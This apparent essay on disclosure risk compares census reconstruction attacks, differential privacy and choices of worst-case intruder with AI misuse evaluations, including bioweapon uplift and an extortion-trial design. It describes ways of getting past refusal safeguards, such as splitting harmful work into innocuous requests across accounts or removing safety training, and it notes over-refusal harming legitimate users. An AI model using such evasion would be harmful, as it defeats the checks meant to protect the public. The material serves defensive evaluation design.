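The calculation is correct, but it concerns exact ages within an age group. The 97 million exact reconstructions use grouped ages, so no exact ages need to be assigned. Muralidhar's argument still matters for people who share a block, sex and age group with others, such as ten men in one of his blocks who could have been distinguished only by their exact ages. An intruder cannot reliably link such people, even if the list of records is certain. According to Abowd and colleagues, 44% of the population are the only person of their sex and age in their block.

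Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, raised a more basic question about what counts as an attack. Using a version of the 2010 tables with the new protections, he guessed that each person had the most common race and ethnicity in their block. He could make these guesses for 98% of people, and they were right on average 75% of the time. The Bureau's attack had also been right 75% of the time, but it covered 85% of people and required the intruder to know each person's age and sex as well as their address. Francis argued that either the new protections had failed or this kind of inference was never a breach of privacy. He thought the latter, since the Bureau publishes census data so that people can learn such things.

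Abowd and colleagues agree that this kind of inference is harmless. Their test is whether an intruder could have drawn the same conclusion if the person had never answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people are White, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is White, whether or not she filled in the form. But suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Without the Asian resident's record, the tables would show only nine White people, and a guess about that resident's race based on them would be wrong. An intruder who guesses correctly must therefore have relied on the resident's own census record.

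A counterfactual measure of risk compares the published data with what they would show without the person. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An in-depth examination of requirements for disclosure risk assessment*, compared this measure with others and concluded that it meets more of the reasonable requirements than any other, though none meets them all. Many of these researchers helped design the new system, so they had a stake in the answer, but their reasoning is sound. The control group in an uplift trial serves the same purpose.

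Francis had asked the Bureau for cases in which re-identification revealed substantially more than the statistics were meant to. The results for the most exposed people are such cases. His criticism of the original headline figures still holds, because those figures mixed such cases with a much larger number of harmless guesses.

None of the three critiques defends the assumption that tables are safe because they aggregate records. Muralidhar writes that someone could have reconstructed every record in the country "very easily" from tables for areas larger than a block. Ruggles and Van Riper say that one set of tables can be rearranged into individual records with near-perfect accuracy, apart from exact age. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a later critique, calls most of the reconstruction simple arithmetic. The critics meant to show that the Bureau had achieved little, but if the arithmetic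 is simple, it made even less sense to allow such detailed tables while forbidding equally detailed microdata.

The critics also doubted that an intruder could know which inferences were true. For many blocks, the published data are enough to verify the list of records, as the calculation of exact reconstructions showed. For other blocks, Dick, Dwork and colleagues developed a method in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* that ranks reconstructed records by how likely they are to be real, so an intruder could start with the most likely ones. But neither method shows whether swapping moved a record or whether the name in the outside file belongs at that address, so the intruder would still need to check some matches by other means.

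Ruggles and Van Riper's remaining objection was that no outsider would spend the time and money on an attack, because the census asks only about basic characteristics that are often available elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues mention more sensitive facts that an intruder might reconstruct, such as a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a flat with more occupants than the lease allows, but they did not try to reconstruct any of them. Their study measures what an intruder could do but does not identify who would do it or why.

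### Transgender youth in Texas

Flaxman and Keyes (2025) studied a specific target and harm in *The Risk of Linked Census Data to Transgender Youth*. In 2022, the governor of Texas directed a state agency to investigate the parents of transgender children who received gender-affirming medical care. Such investigations require the state to know which teenagers are transgender, as Flaxman and Keyes explain in Scientific American's *How Census Data Put Trans Children at Risk*. They feared the state could find out by comparing two censuses, because a child's parents might have reported one sex in 2010 and the other in 2020.

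The attack first reconstructs records of the children in each block in 2010 and keeps those with a unique combination of age, race and ethnicity. It then searches the same block in 2020 for someone ten years older with the same race and ethnicity but a different sex. It needs no outside file, but it yields a block and an age, not a name.

Flaxman and Keyes tested the attack on a simulated population modelled on Texas. They assumed that 0.2% of the 3,095,857 children under eight in 2010 were transgender and would have a different sex recorded in 2020. They also assumed that 23% of children would still live at the same address, since the attack fails for those who move. This left 1,424 children at risk. The attack found 657 of them when the tables had no protection, 605 when the Bureau swapped 5% of households in both censuses, and 194 when it used swapping in 2010 and its new method in 2020.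 According to the study, no greater protection against this attack is achievable.

The attack also picked out many children who were not transgender. An earlier version of the results, in *The risk of linked census data to transgender children* (Flaxman, 2022), reported 77,426 false positives and 605 correct identifications, so only 0.78% of the children identified were transgender. Most of the false positives were presumably cases where a boy moved away and a girl of the same age and race moved in. The Scientific American article gives the 605 without the false positives, which makes the attack seem much more accurate than it was.

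The danger of such a list depends on what the state wants to do with it. A child picked from the list is about four times as likely to be transgender as a child picked at random (0.78% against 0.2%), but an agency that investigated every family on it would be wrong 128 times out of 129. It would probably do better with reports from schools or doctors, an example of what Elliot and Dale call "goals achievable by other means". The list would be more useful to an agency that wanted to narrow down information it already had. An agency that did not mind being wrong could also use it to intimidate thousands of families, including those whose children are not transgender.

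Flaxman acknowledged other weaknesses in the simulation. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to move house and that families report race identically in both censuses, and it ignores changes to block boundaries. He suggested that the Bureau could check the results against its confidential records.

Even so, the study answers part of Ruggles and Van Riper's objection. It shows that sex, one of the least sensitive questions on the form, becomes sensitive when someone compares the answers from two censuses. It also names an attacker with a stated policy, resources and records of its own. Whether the list would be useful to that attacker is still open to argument, but evidence about the agency and its alternatives could settle it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Privacy Concerns* (2023), the privacy lawyer John Davisson also disputed that protection is pointless when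 data brokers already sell similar facts. He argued that the scale and accuracy of census data make them especially useful for confirming and adding to what brokers hold.

### Why a stronger attacker would not have exposed the mistake

The Bureau could not have found its error by assuming a smarter or richer intruder. If it had tested its microdata against someone with unlimited money and a perfect outside file, it would have protected the microdata more strongly but still published the tables, because its rules treated them as safe from everyone. Making the attackers stronger doesn't test an assumption about method, because that assumption applies to every attacker on the list.

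An evaluator needs to check such assumptions in a separate step. The evaluator should list each reason for not testing something, identify the conditions under which that reason would fail, and have a specialist try to make it fail. Abowd and colleagues compare their work to security tests in which a company hires people to break into its computers, and they recommend repeating it as attack methods improve. The Bureau did its reconstruction years after the tables were public, when it could no longer withdraw them.

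AI evaluators make an assumption much like the Bureau's when they score a model's answers one at a time. A hundred individually harmless answers may together provide a complete plan, just as 34 individually harmless census tables together produced a list of residents. Scoring whole sessions would partly solve this, but an attacker could still divide the work among several accounts or models.

### Tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons

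Evaluations of biological risk often also assume that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Their preprint defines tacit knowledge as skill that people gain through hands-on experience and cannot easily put into words. If the assumption is correct, a model that only produces text cannot take a novice all the way to a weapon, however good its instructions are.

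Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* explains the case for the barrier with the most basic task in biology, moving liquid from one container to another. People learn the unwritten details by watching someone else do it. AI changes a great deal if the hard part of making a weapon is finding information, but it adds less, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice.

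*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts. It cites two early studies that found little benefit from AI. In an OpenAI study with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant improvement in accuracy over the internet alone. In a RAND exercise, plans made with a model were not significantly more viable than plans made without one.

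These two results are weak evidence for the barrier. Both studies judged answers or plans, so neither measured whether participants could do the laboratory work. If tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, the models should have improved the plans without helping in the laboratory. Both studies also used models that are now very old. Laboratory trials with novices test the barrier more directly, and the review describes their results as mixed.

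Brent and McKelvey think that safety assessments have overestimated the barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses, and earlier efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these cases they identify elements of success in technical work that a model can describe in words. They then question three 2024 models about producing a live virus and judge the guidance accurate.

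The Norwegian case shows that at least one determined person managed difficult chemistry, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive is different from making a virus. Nobody in the study followed the models' instructions, so the study shows only that their guidance was accurate. That still undermines the claim that the necessary knowledge cannot be written down. Anyone who relies on that claim should be able to name a step that no text can explain and show that novices fail at it.

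*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) found that access to models substantially raised novices' performance, often to expert level or above, on tasks that included designing experiments and working out why a procedure had failed. It concludes that models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. But participants did everything on a computer, so the result supports the claim about expertise much more strongly than the claim about hands-on skill.

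Some of the disagreement comes from using one term for two kinds of knowledge. Experienced scientists know many useful facts that nobody has bothered to write down, such as what usually goes wrong at a certain step. They also have physical skill, such as a steady hand. A model can supply the unwritten facts if it has learned them, but it cannot give its user physical skill.

Tests of tacit knowledge mostly measure unwritten facts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the Virology Capabilities Test as more informative than two other common tests, partly because it targets this kind of practical knowledge. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on it in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. The test is multiple-choice, so it can only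 cover knowledge that can be put into words. The result therefore suggests that unwritten facts were no longer much of a barrier by 2025, but it provides no evidence about physical skill.

A lack of physical skill could still stop an attacker who works alone by hand. But the attacker might recruit someone who has the skill, pay a laboratory that doesn't know the purpose of the work, or use automated equipment. The September 2026 review lists AI-operated laboratories among its concerns. Such methods would get around the barrier without anyone having to learn the skill, much as reconstruction got around the rules for microdata without using the microdata. A developer that counts on tacit knowledge as a barrier should therefore use harmless substitutes for the dangerous work to test these routes as well as a novice's manual skill.

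The evidence does not show that the barrier has gone, but it is too mixed for a developer to leave out tests on the assumption that the barrier still holds, especially when a mistake could lead to so many deaths. A developer that relies on the barrier should say so in the specification and name the result that would change its mind, such as novices completing a harmless but equally delicate laboratory task with a model's help.

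### Assumptions about the extortion group's methods

The evaluator's plan for the extortion trial contains several assumptions about method.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The group has to break into the company's own network | A supplier may hold the same data | Add a simulated supplier and count data taken from it |
| Safeguards that refuse harmful requests will stop the group | The group may divide the work into requests that each look harmless | Score whole sessions, including sessions on other models |
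| Data without names are useless for extortion | An AI agent may be able to identify the people in them | Include nameless records and count correct identifications |
| Beginners cannot negotiate convincingly | The model may write all of their messages | Let the model write to the people playing the managers |

The third assumption would have been reasonable a few years ago, but re-identification agents like Thees and colleagues' have made it unsafe.

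Before the trial, the evaluator should pay a security specialist to spend a week trying to defeat each assumption. The specialist can be far more skilled than the two extortionists, because the purpose is to learn whether a method exists. If one does, the evaluator must then use the entries for skill and money to judge whether the group could find it, buy it or have a model carry it out.

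## Choosing between a realistic attacker and a worst case

The evaluator has described two extortionists of modest skill with $5,000 to spend. Someone could object that other users of the model will be more capable, and that a safe test should assume the strongest attacker imaginable. Statistical offices have argued about this choice for decades. Some of their methods protect data against any intruder, while critics of these methods want protection only against people likely to misuse the data.

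### The intruder who already has the data

The most extreme intruder in disclosure control already knows all the original values in the file. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *A Summary of Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing in the Local Setting*, call this a maximum-knowledge intruder. To test a file against this intruder, an office tries to match each protected record to its original. If it can match only a few, an intruder who uses the same method with less information should do no better.

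Assuming that an intruder has the complete original file saves the office from guessing which key variables the intruder has. However, nobody with that file would learn anything from a protected copy. The test measures how thoroughly the office has disguised the records. This is useful for comparing two methods of protection, but it doesn't estimate the risk from any real person.

An office can also set a limit on risk in advance. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer contrast this with the traditional practice of protecting a file first and then measuring the remaining risk. An early example is k-anonymity, which requires each combination of key-variable values in the file to appear in at least k records. An intruder who knows a target's key variables then has at most a 1/k chance of picking the right record. But the office must choose which columns count as key variables, and the limit fails if an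 intruder knows the target's value in a column it left out.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy removes that decision. It requires an office to add random error, or noise, to what it publishes, and it limits how much the results can depend on any one person's record. Lin and colleagues give the condition as:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the method that produces the published results. D and D′ are two versions of the data that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. The office chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more protection. The other parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. If δ is zero, no published result can be more than e^ε times as likely with one version of the data as with the other.

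Suppose an office wants to publish how many Asian residents a census block has. An intruder knows the race of everyone in the block except one woman. The true count is 7 if she is Asian and 6 if she is not, so the intruder could work out from an exact count whether she is Asian. To prevent this, the office adds a random whole number to the count before publishing it. That number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at each step.

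| Published count | Probability if she is Asian | Probability if she is not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 8 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Every published count is exactly twice as likely under one possibility as under the other, so e^ε = 2 and ε is about 0.69. An intruder who started at even odds that she is Asian will end up either two-thirds or one-third sure of it. The intruder already knew everything else about the block, and no other information would help them learn more from the published count. This is why Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe differential privacy as making no assumptions about an intruder's outside knowledge.

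The noise makes the count wrong two-thirds of the time, by 1.3 people on average. An error that size hardly matters in a city with 70,000 Asian residents but matters a great deal in a block with seven.

The protection weakens as the office publishes more. If it published ten such counts, each with its own noise, their ε values would add up, and the combined results could be up to 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely under one possibility as under the other. The intruder could then go from 50% to 99.9% sure. Offices therefore set a total ε, called a privacy-loss budget, and divide it among everything they publish.

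The guarantee also has limits. It applies to one person at a time, so if an intruder wanted to know whether a family of three was Asian, the ratio in the example could reach 2^3 = 8. It doesn't stop anyone from guessing a person's race from the makeup of the area, or protect people if someone steals the original data. It also doesn't determine which value of ε is safe, so the office still has to judge how much risk to accept.

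### The 2020 census and the ban on noise

After reconstructing the 2010 records, the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. It kept each state's total population exact and added noise to the counts for smaller areas. It aimed to keep the data accurate enough for drawing voting districts. Its target for areas with at least 500 people was to keep the largest racial or ethnic group's share within 5 percentage points of the original figure at least 95% of the time.

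Single blocks were much less accurate. In 2022 The New York Times described a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river but had 14 residents in the published data. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. That advice doesn't help a small town or tribal area that needs its own figure.

The formal guarantee was weak. For the records of people in the redistricting data, the Bureau set ε at 17.14, and e^17.14 is about 28 million. The guarantee therefore allows an intruder who first gave a fact a one-in-a-million chance to become 97% sure of it. Real attacks should achieve much less, because the Bureau divided the budget among a very large number of counts. But the formula alone couldn't show that this value was safe, so the Bureau needed to test the method against a particular attacker, even though it had chosen protection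 against any attacker. Abowd and colleagues tested the 2020 method against reconstruction attacks and report that it defeats them. They conclude that the alternatives, stronger swapping and withholding figures, would either have failed to protect people or have made the data too inaccurate for redistricting.

The Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, has since banned the method in an order of 4 June 2026 that rules out "any use of noise infusion" in statistical products. Under the new ranking of methods, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau must first try coarsening, which means publishing broader categories or larger areas. It may suppress figures only as a last resort. The department's stated aim is to give the public accurate and objective information.

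Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, objects that banning a tool doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and confidentiality. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), APDU, an association of data users, expects the order to result in less privacy, less usable data, or both. It also reports that data from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey, have been delayed indefinitely. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which it has called insufficient.

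Bureau officials confirmed at a conference in August that they would have to withdraw entire datasets, according to attendees' notes in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. They denied any political motive. One official added that small populations are also "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". Noise does distort small counts most, but coarsening could remove those counts altogether. In September the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) said that most decisions were still open, including which products the order covers.

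The order changes which defences the Bureau may use, but not who might attack. Coarse counts are still exact, and enough exact counts can determine individual records, as the 2010 tables showed. If the Bureau still wants to protect people against reconstruction, it will have to publish far fewer tables.

### The case for planning around real users

In *User-centred threat identification for anonymised microdata*, Hafner, Lenz and Ritchie argue that statistical offices should stop planning for the worst case. They accept it as a common basis for comparing methods in research but give four reasons not to use it when deciding what to release.

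Their first reason is that an office which considers only the worst possible harm, and not the likely benefits, would never release anything. Their second is that nobody has observed the worst case. Standard software often matches a protected file against the original data, as if an intruder had them, but real commercial databases match official records poorly. Third, the usual worst case is only the worst one that is easy to calculate. It would be worse if someone put the original data on the internet, because no protection of the released file would then help. Finally, choosing a worst case takes as much subjective judgement as choosing any other scenario.

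Most of the evidence about behaviour concerns researchers with permission to use confidential data. One secure facility recorded three deliberate breaches of its rules and about ten mistakes in some 6,000 visits over ten years. None was an attempt to identify anyone. In the most serious case that Hafner and colleagues describe, researchers exploited a flaw to download a dataset piece by piece over several months because they wanted it on their own computers.

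If the facility would have noticed any attempt at re-identification, and visits were independent, seeing no attempts in 6,000 visits suggests with 95% confidence that fewer than about one visit in 2,000 involves one. This is useful evidence about vetted researchers under supervision, but much weaker evidence about files that researchers take away, because nobody watches what they do with them. Hafner and colleagues reply that the field is small and openly discusses its breaches, but it can only discuss breaches that somebody noticed.

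The argument is weakest for public files, because a single malicious person anywhere, now or in the future, might be enough to compromise one. In *Evidence-based, context-sensitive, user-centred, risk-managed SDC planning*, Hafner, Lenz and colleagues (2015) argued for replacing the "intruder" with an "idiot" when planning for researchers, but accepted that pressure groups do attack published tables. In one British case, campaigners worked out from abortion statistics which doctor had performed late abortions, though they identified no patients.

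### The business survey

Hafner, Lenz and Ritchie tried their approach on the Community Innovation Survey, which asks companies across the EU about new products and methods. Companies are harder to hide than people, because a country may have only one very large firm in an industry. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had protected the file for researchers by microaggregating every continuous variable, such as turnover. Microaggregation replaces each value with the average of a small group of similar records. Researchers told the team that the resulting data were too unreliable for real research.

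The old method was also inconsistent. Its designers said that deliberate misuse was not a risk and identified no other risk, but they still altered all the values.

For the 2010 survey, the team started with the users. It reviewed 11 research papers and drew on nine years of experience running a secure facility where researchers used the same data. Most researchers ran regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with others, so the new file had to preserve those relationships. The team found three believable ways in which a researcher might disclose something by accident:

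- publishing a table in which a total covers only one or two companies
- commenting that one company dominates a cell in a table
- commenting that one company dominates the whole dataset

None of these requires altering every company's figures. The team grouped head-office locations and put employment into bands. It averaged turnover only for companies that dominated the top size class of their industry and country, and only if a user could be certain that they belonged in that class. It also had to include a few neighbouring companies in the averages. In total, the team altered 0.53% of turnover values, whereas the old method had altered every value of every continuous variable. Regression estimates that were statistically significant at the 10% level changed by less than 5%.

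Eurostat accepted the method and released the file in 2016. The improvement came from different assumptions about who would use the data and what could go wrong, not from a new statistical technique. The case shows how much more data a worst-case assumption can lead a team to alter, but the 0.53% measures only how little this team changed, not how well the new file would resist an attack. None of the three scenarios covered a rival company obtaining a copy. Hafner and colleagues considered such attacks but thought the file would give an attacker little of value, since company accounts and patents reveal more.

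The benefit was also smaller than expected. Demand for the file stayed about the same after 2016, so the better data did not attract more researchers, though existing users presumably got more reliable results.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

Data protection law falls between the two sides. Under Recital 26 of the UK GDPR, which came from EU law, an organisation must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. Relevant factors include the cost, the time required, the available technology and how it is developing. The ICO tells organisations to consider whether identification is reasonably likely in the circumstances, not whether it is "conceivably likely". It suggests a motivated intruder as the starting point for judging this. The guidance has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.

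The likelihood that someone will identify people in a dataset can change even if the data stays the same. The ICO advises organisations to give more weight to a method as it becomes cheaper and more practical. For example, an organisation may once have thought it unlikely that anyone would identify people from phone location histories, but it could hardly defend that view now that an AI agent can do it for a few dollars.

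According to Hafner and colleagues, German law has used a more specific test, under which a dataset counts as anonymous if extracting identified information would cost more than the information is worth. This gives an office something to estimate, but it works badly if the intruder wants something other than the information, as a journalist trying to discredit a census does. The test also leaves out the harm to the victim, which can be much greater than the value to the intruder.

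Applied to AI, a legal test of reasonable likelihood would exclude some fanciful attackers, such as a billionaire who could build a weapon without any model. But the test was designed for harm to individuals, and an AI developer may need to consider a quite unlikely attacker if that attacker could kill thousands of people.

### High-end attackers and worst cases in AI evaluation

AI evaluators often speak of testing a model's upper limit, but this can mean different standards. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities to avoid underestimating what they can do. Under its safety policy, OpenAI aims for the high end of what attackers could elicit. The institute's standard depends on the model, while OpenAI's depends on the attackers it expects. A capability that no expected attacker could draw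 out would therefore count only under the institute's standard.

The EU's standard combines elements of both approaches. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Developers must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and must also test the model as they expect people to use it, for example with the same tools.

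The words "at least" make the state of the art a minimum in every case, so a developer can't justify weak elicitation by pointing to a weak attacker in its scenario. If the scenario involves an attacker who could do better than the state of the art, the developer has to do better too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' reports with the code, leaves out "at least" when it summarises the matching requirement, which makes a minimum look like a target. The methods it found in the reports included flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in cyber tests, and giving the model five attempts at some questions about weapons.

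The code doesn't define how capable the misuse actors are. Developers write their own risk scenarios, so they largely choose the attacker they have to match. The code's glossary is far more exact about who might steal a model. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months, up to €1 million, major existing infrastructure for attacks and no prior access to the company. The drafters could have described misuse actors just as precisely, which would have made it easier for a regulator to check whether a developer had matched them.

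OpenAI attempted a worst-case test in August 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model, which Wallace and colleagues described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open models but did not substantially advance the state of the art.

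This attacker was much stronger than one who only writes prompts, and had expertise and training systems that few criminals have. But the study could cover only training methods and tools that existed in 2025, and the weights will remain available as both improve. The comparison with o3 is also incomplete, because an attacker can get o3 only with its safeguards on, whereas an open model works without them. A less capable open model may therefore be more useful to someone who wants dangerous help. The comparison with other open models is more relevant, since an attacker could already have retrained those.

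### Why AI evaluation has no equivalent of ε

An AI counterpart to differential privacy would have to limit what a model adds for every possible attacker. Using the uplift ratio, the condition might be:

Pr(harm with the model) ≤ e^ε × Pr(harm without it), for every attacker

If ε were 0.69, no attacker's chance of success could more than double. An evaluator can estimate the two probabilities for particular attackers in a trial, but nobody knows how to build a useful model that satisfies this condition for every attacker.

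A statistical office can prove its guarantee because it knows exactly how much one person can change a count, and it chooses the noise. A model's developer cannot do the same, because it does not know everything the model can do and cannot list the questions people will ask or the information they will combine with the answers. Adding random errors to the answers would not help much, because the errors would spoil legitimate work and a patient attacker could ask again. Developers can train a model with differential privacy, but this limits only what the model reveals about individual people's training data, not what a user does with its help.

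The condition is also stricter than it looks, because if an attacker has no chance of success without the model, the right-hand side is zero and the model could not raise that attacker's chance at all. Even so, a developer that achieved a low ε might cause serious harm, since doubling a large group's small chance of causing a catastrophe is not obviously acceptable.

AI developers therefore have to argue from tests on particular attackers and a stated limit on the risk they will accept. Most have not stated that limit clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Critics could challenge the Census Bureau's ε of 17.14 because the Bureau had published it.

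### Which attacker should decide

The choice between a realistic attacker and a worst case should depend on the release, and probably most on whether the developer can reverse it. A developer that hosts its own model can start with a realistic attacker and correct the choice if it was wrong, but one that publishes weights should plan for attackers stronger than any it expects today.

The number of users matters because a large enough group will contain unusual people. Suppose one user in 100,000 is a highly capable attacker. A release to 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of including at least one, but a release to a million is almost certain to include one. Hafner and colleagues could reasonably plan for careless researchers because the file went to a small group whose credentials Eurostat could check. An AI developer can make a similar argument if it gives a less restricted model only to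 vetted security firms, but not if it sells the model to anyone.

Severe harm justifies planning for less likely attackers. An attack that would do 10,000 times as much damage as another deserves equal attention even if it is 10,000 times less likely. Estimates of such low probabilities are little better than guesses, so a developer has good reason to assume the attacker exists.

Overprotection also harms people. When the Census Bureau withholds figures for a small community, people there may lose evidence they need to argue for services. A model that refuses ordinary questions about viruses or network security hampers doctors and defenders, who far outnumber attackers. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody investigates when research doesn't happen.

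The drawbacks of a worst-case test come mainly from acting on its result, for example by restricting a model for everyone. Running the test takes only staff time and computing. A developer can therefore always test against a very strong attacker but base its restrictions on a more realistic one, provided that it can reverse the release.

### What a failed attack proves

Testing with a strong attacker also makes a negative result more informative. If experts fail to get dangerous help from a model, that suggests weaker attackers would fail too, whereas experts might still succeed where beginners have failed. The drawback is that an expert's success is little evidence of what beginners could do. If beginners get dangerous help, experts with the same access can presumably get it too.

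An invented example shows the size of the difference. An evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous capability. If the model has it, a weak test would find it 20% of the time and a strong test 90% of the time. If the model lacks it, each test gives a false alarm 2% of the time.

| Test | Probability of the capability after a negative result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
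| Weak attacker | 45% | 91% |
| Strong attacker | 9% | 98% |

A negative result from the weak test lowers the evaluator's estimate only from 50% to 45%. A positive result is nearly as convincing as one from the strong test, and it also shows that little skill is needed. A developer that reports finding no dangerous capability therefore tells readers very little unless it also describes how hard it looked.

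Evaluators cannot always imitate a strong enough attacker. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state. They can partly compensate by using versions of a model without safety training, or by training it further, which ordinary users of a hosted model cannot do. A state that stole the weights could do both, so how far a negative result can be relied on depends on the developer's security as well as on the test.

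A stronger attacker must also be at least as good as the realistic one in every way that matters. Security professionals know more about networks than the two extortionists, but they may be worse at frightening a company into paying. If they fail at that part, we can't conclude that the extortionists would fail too.

### The deciding attacker in the extortion trial

The evaluator now adds a stronger group and records in advance how its results will be used.

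| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker who decides the launch conditions | The two extortionists, because the developer hosts the model and can restrict it later |
| Stronger group, tested first | Three security professionals and an experienced ransom negotiator, with $100,000, safeguards off and further training allowed |
| If the stronger group cannot obtain data | Run only a small version of the break-in trial with beginners, as a check |
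| If the stronger group obtains data | Run the full trial with beginners |
| Bluffing without data | Test with beginners in either case |
| If the developer plans to publish the weights | The stronger group's result decides |

The third entry still includes a small trial because the professionals might fail for reasons that wouldn't apply to a beginner, such as relying on familiar methods instead of letting the model choose. The last entry matters most because a result that justifies offering the model through paid accounts would not justify publishing its weights, even with the same model and the same two extortionists.

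## Turning the assumptions into a probability

The specification describes the two extortionists in detail, but it doesn't estimate how often people like them would succeed. Similarly, the researchers who asked for microdata from the 1991 British census had a description of an intruder but needed a number to support their request.

### The 1991 calculation

In *The Case for Samples of Anonymized Records from the 1991 Census*, Marsh, Skinner and colleagues (1991) multiplied the probabilities of four conditions for identifying a particular person in the released sample.

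| Condition | Probability | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| The person is in the sample | 0.02 | The design of the file, a 2% sample |
| Nobody else in the area has the same key variables | 0.02 | Census data from Tuscany |
| The census and the intruder's source record those variables identically | 0.6 | Evidence from a range of datasets |
| The intruder can verify that the match is correct | 0.001 | An assumption |

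0.02 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁷

The result is about one in four million. Only the first factor was certain. For the second, Marsh and colleagues counted the people in the 1980 census of Tuscany who were unique on the eight key variables. In areas of about 100,000 people, 2.4% were unique, so they used 0.02 in the calculation. This assumes that the British are about as varied as the Tuscans.

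Marsh and colleagues estimated the fourth factor as zero. A zero would have made the whole product zero, so they used 0.001 instead.

### Matching the census with a household survey

Ten years later, Dale and Elliot, who devised the 11-heading scheme for describing attacks, checked these numbers in *Proposals for 2001 SARs*. They wanted a larger sample of anonymised records (SAR) from the next census and now had the 1991 files to test. British data gave a higher figure for uniqueness. In areas of 120,000 people, 4.8% were unique on seven characteristics. These included ethnic group, which Marsh and colleagues had not used and which singles out people in small minorities.

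To study the third factor, Dale and Elliot tried to match the census sample with the General Household Survey, a government survey of about 12,000 households. They made the test easy for the intruder by using two sets of data that the same office had collected in the same year, with similar questions. Even so, it took several months to make 18 characteristics comparable.

About 480 people should have been in both files by chance, but more than 11,000 survey records exactly matched at least one census record, and 690 of those matched more than a hundred. Dale and Elliot then looked only at people surveyed in April 1991, about 43 of whom should have been in the census sample. They found 219 survey records that matched only one census record. The statistical office checked these matches and found that 6 were correct.

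A one-to-one match therefore had a 6/219 = 2.7% chance of being right. The chance was this low partly because 98% of the people in the survey were not in the census sample, so they could only match a stranger who resembled them. The other reason is data divergence, meaning the two files described the same person differently.

Elliot separated these causes with a simulation that Skinner and Elliot, in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Microdata*, explain. It takes a record out of the sample, puts it back with a probability equal to the sampling fraction, and looks for matches. A record that was unique in the sample and goes back in will match itself, which is correct. If a record had one twin in the sample and stays out, it will match the twin, which is wrong. The share of one-to-one matches that are correct is then:

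θ = πn₁ ÷ (πn₁ + 2(1 − π)n₂)

Here π is the sampling fraction, n₁ is the number of unique records, and n₂ is the number of pairs. For example, a hypothetical 2% sample with 1,000 unique records and 106 pairs gives 20 ÷ (20 + 208), or about 8.8%.

For the real census sample, the simulation also gave 8.8%, the share of one-to-one matches that would be correct if both files recorded everyone identically. The actual share was 2.7%, so Dale and Elliot estimated data divergence as 1 − 0.027/0.088, which they give as about 0.68. By that estimate, only about 32% of people had the same entries for all 18 characteristics in both files.

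People also change between the census and an attack. In a survey that interviewed the same people every year, Dale and Elliot found that 55% had the same marital status, employment status and housing tenure in 1993 as in 1991. They multiplied 0.32 by 0.55 to get 0.18, and recalculated the risk:

0.02 × 0.048 × 0.18 × 0.001 = 1.73 × 10⁻⁷

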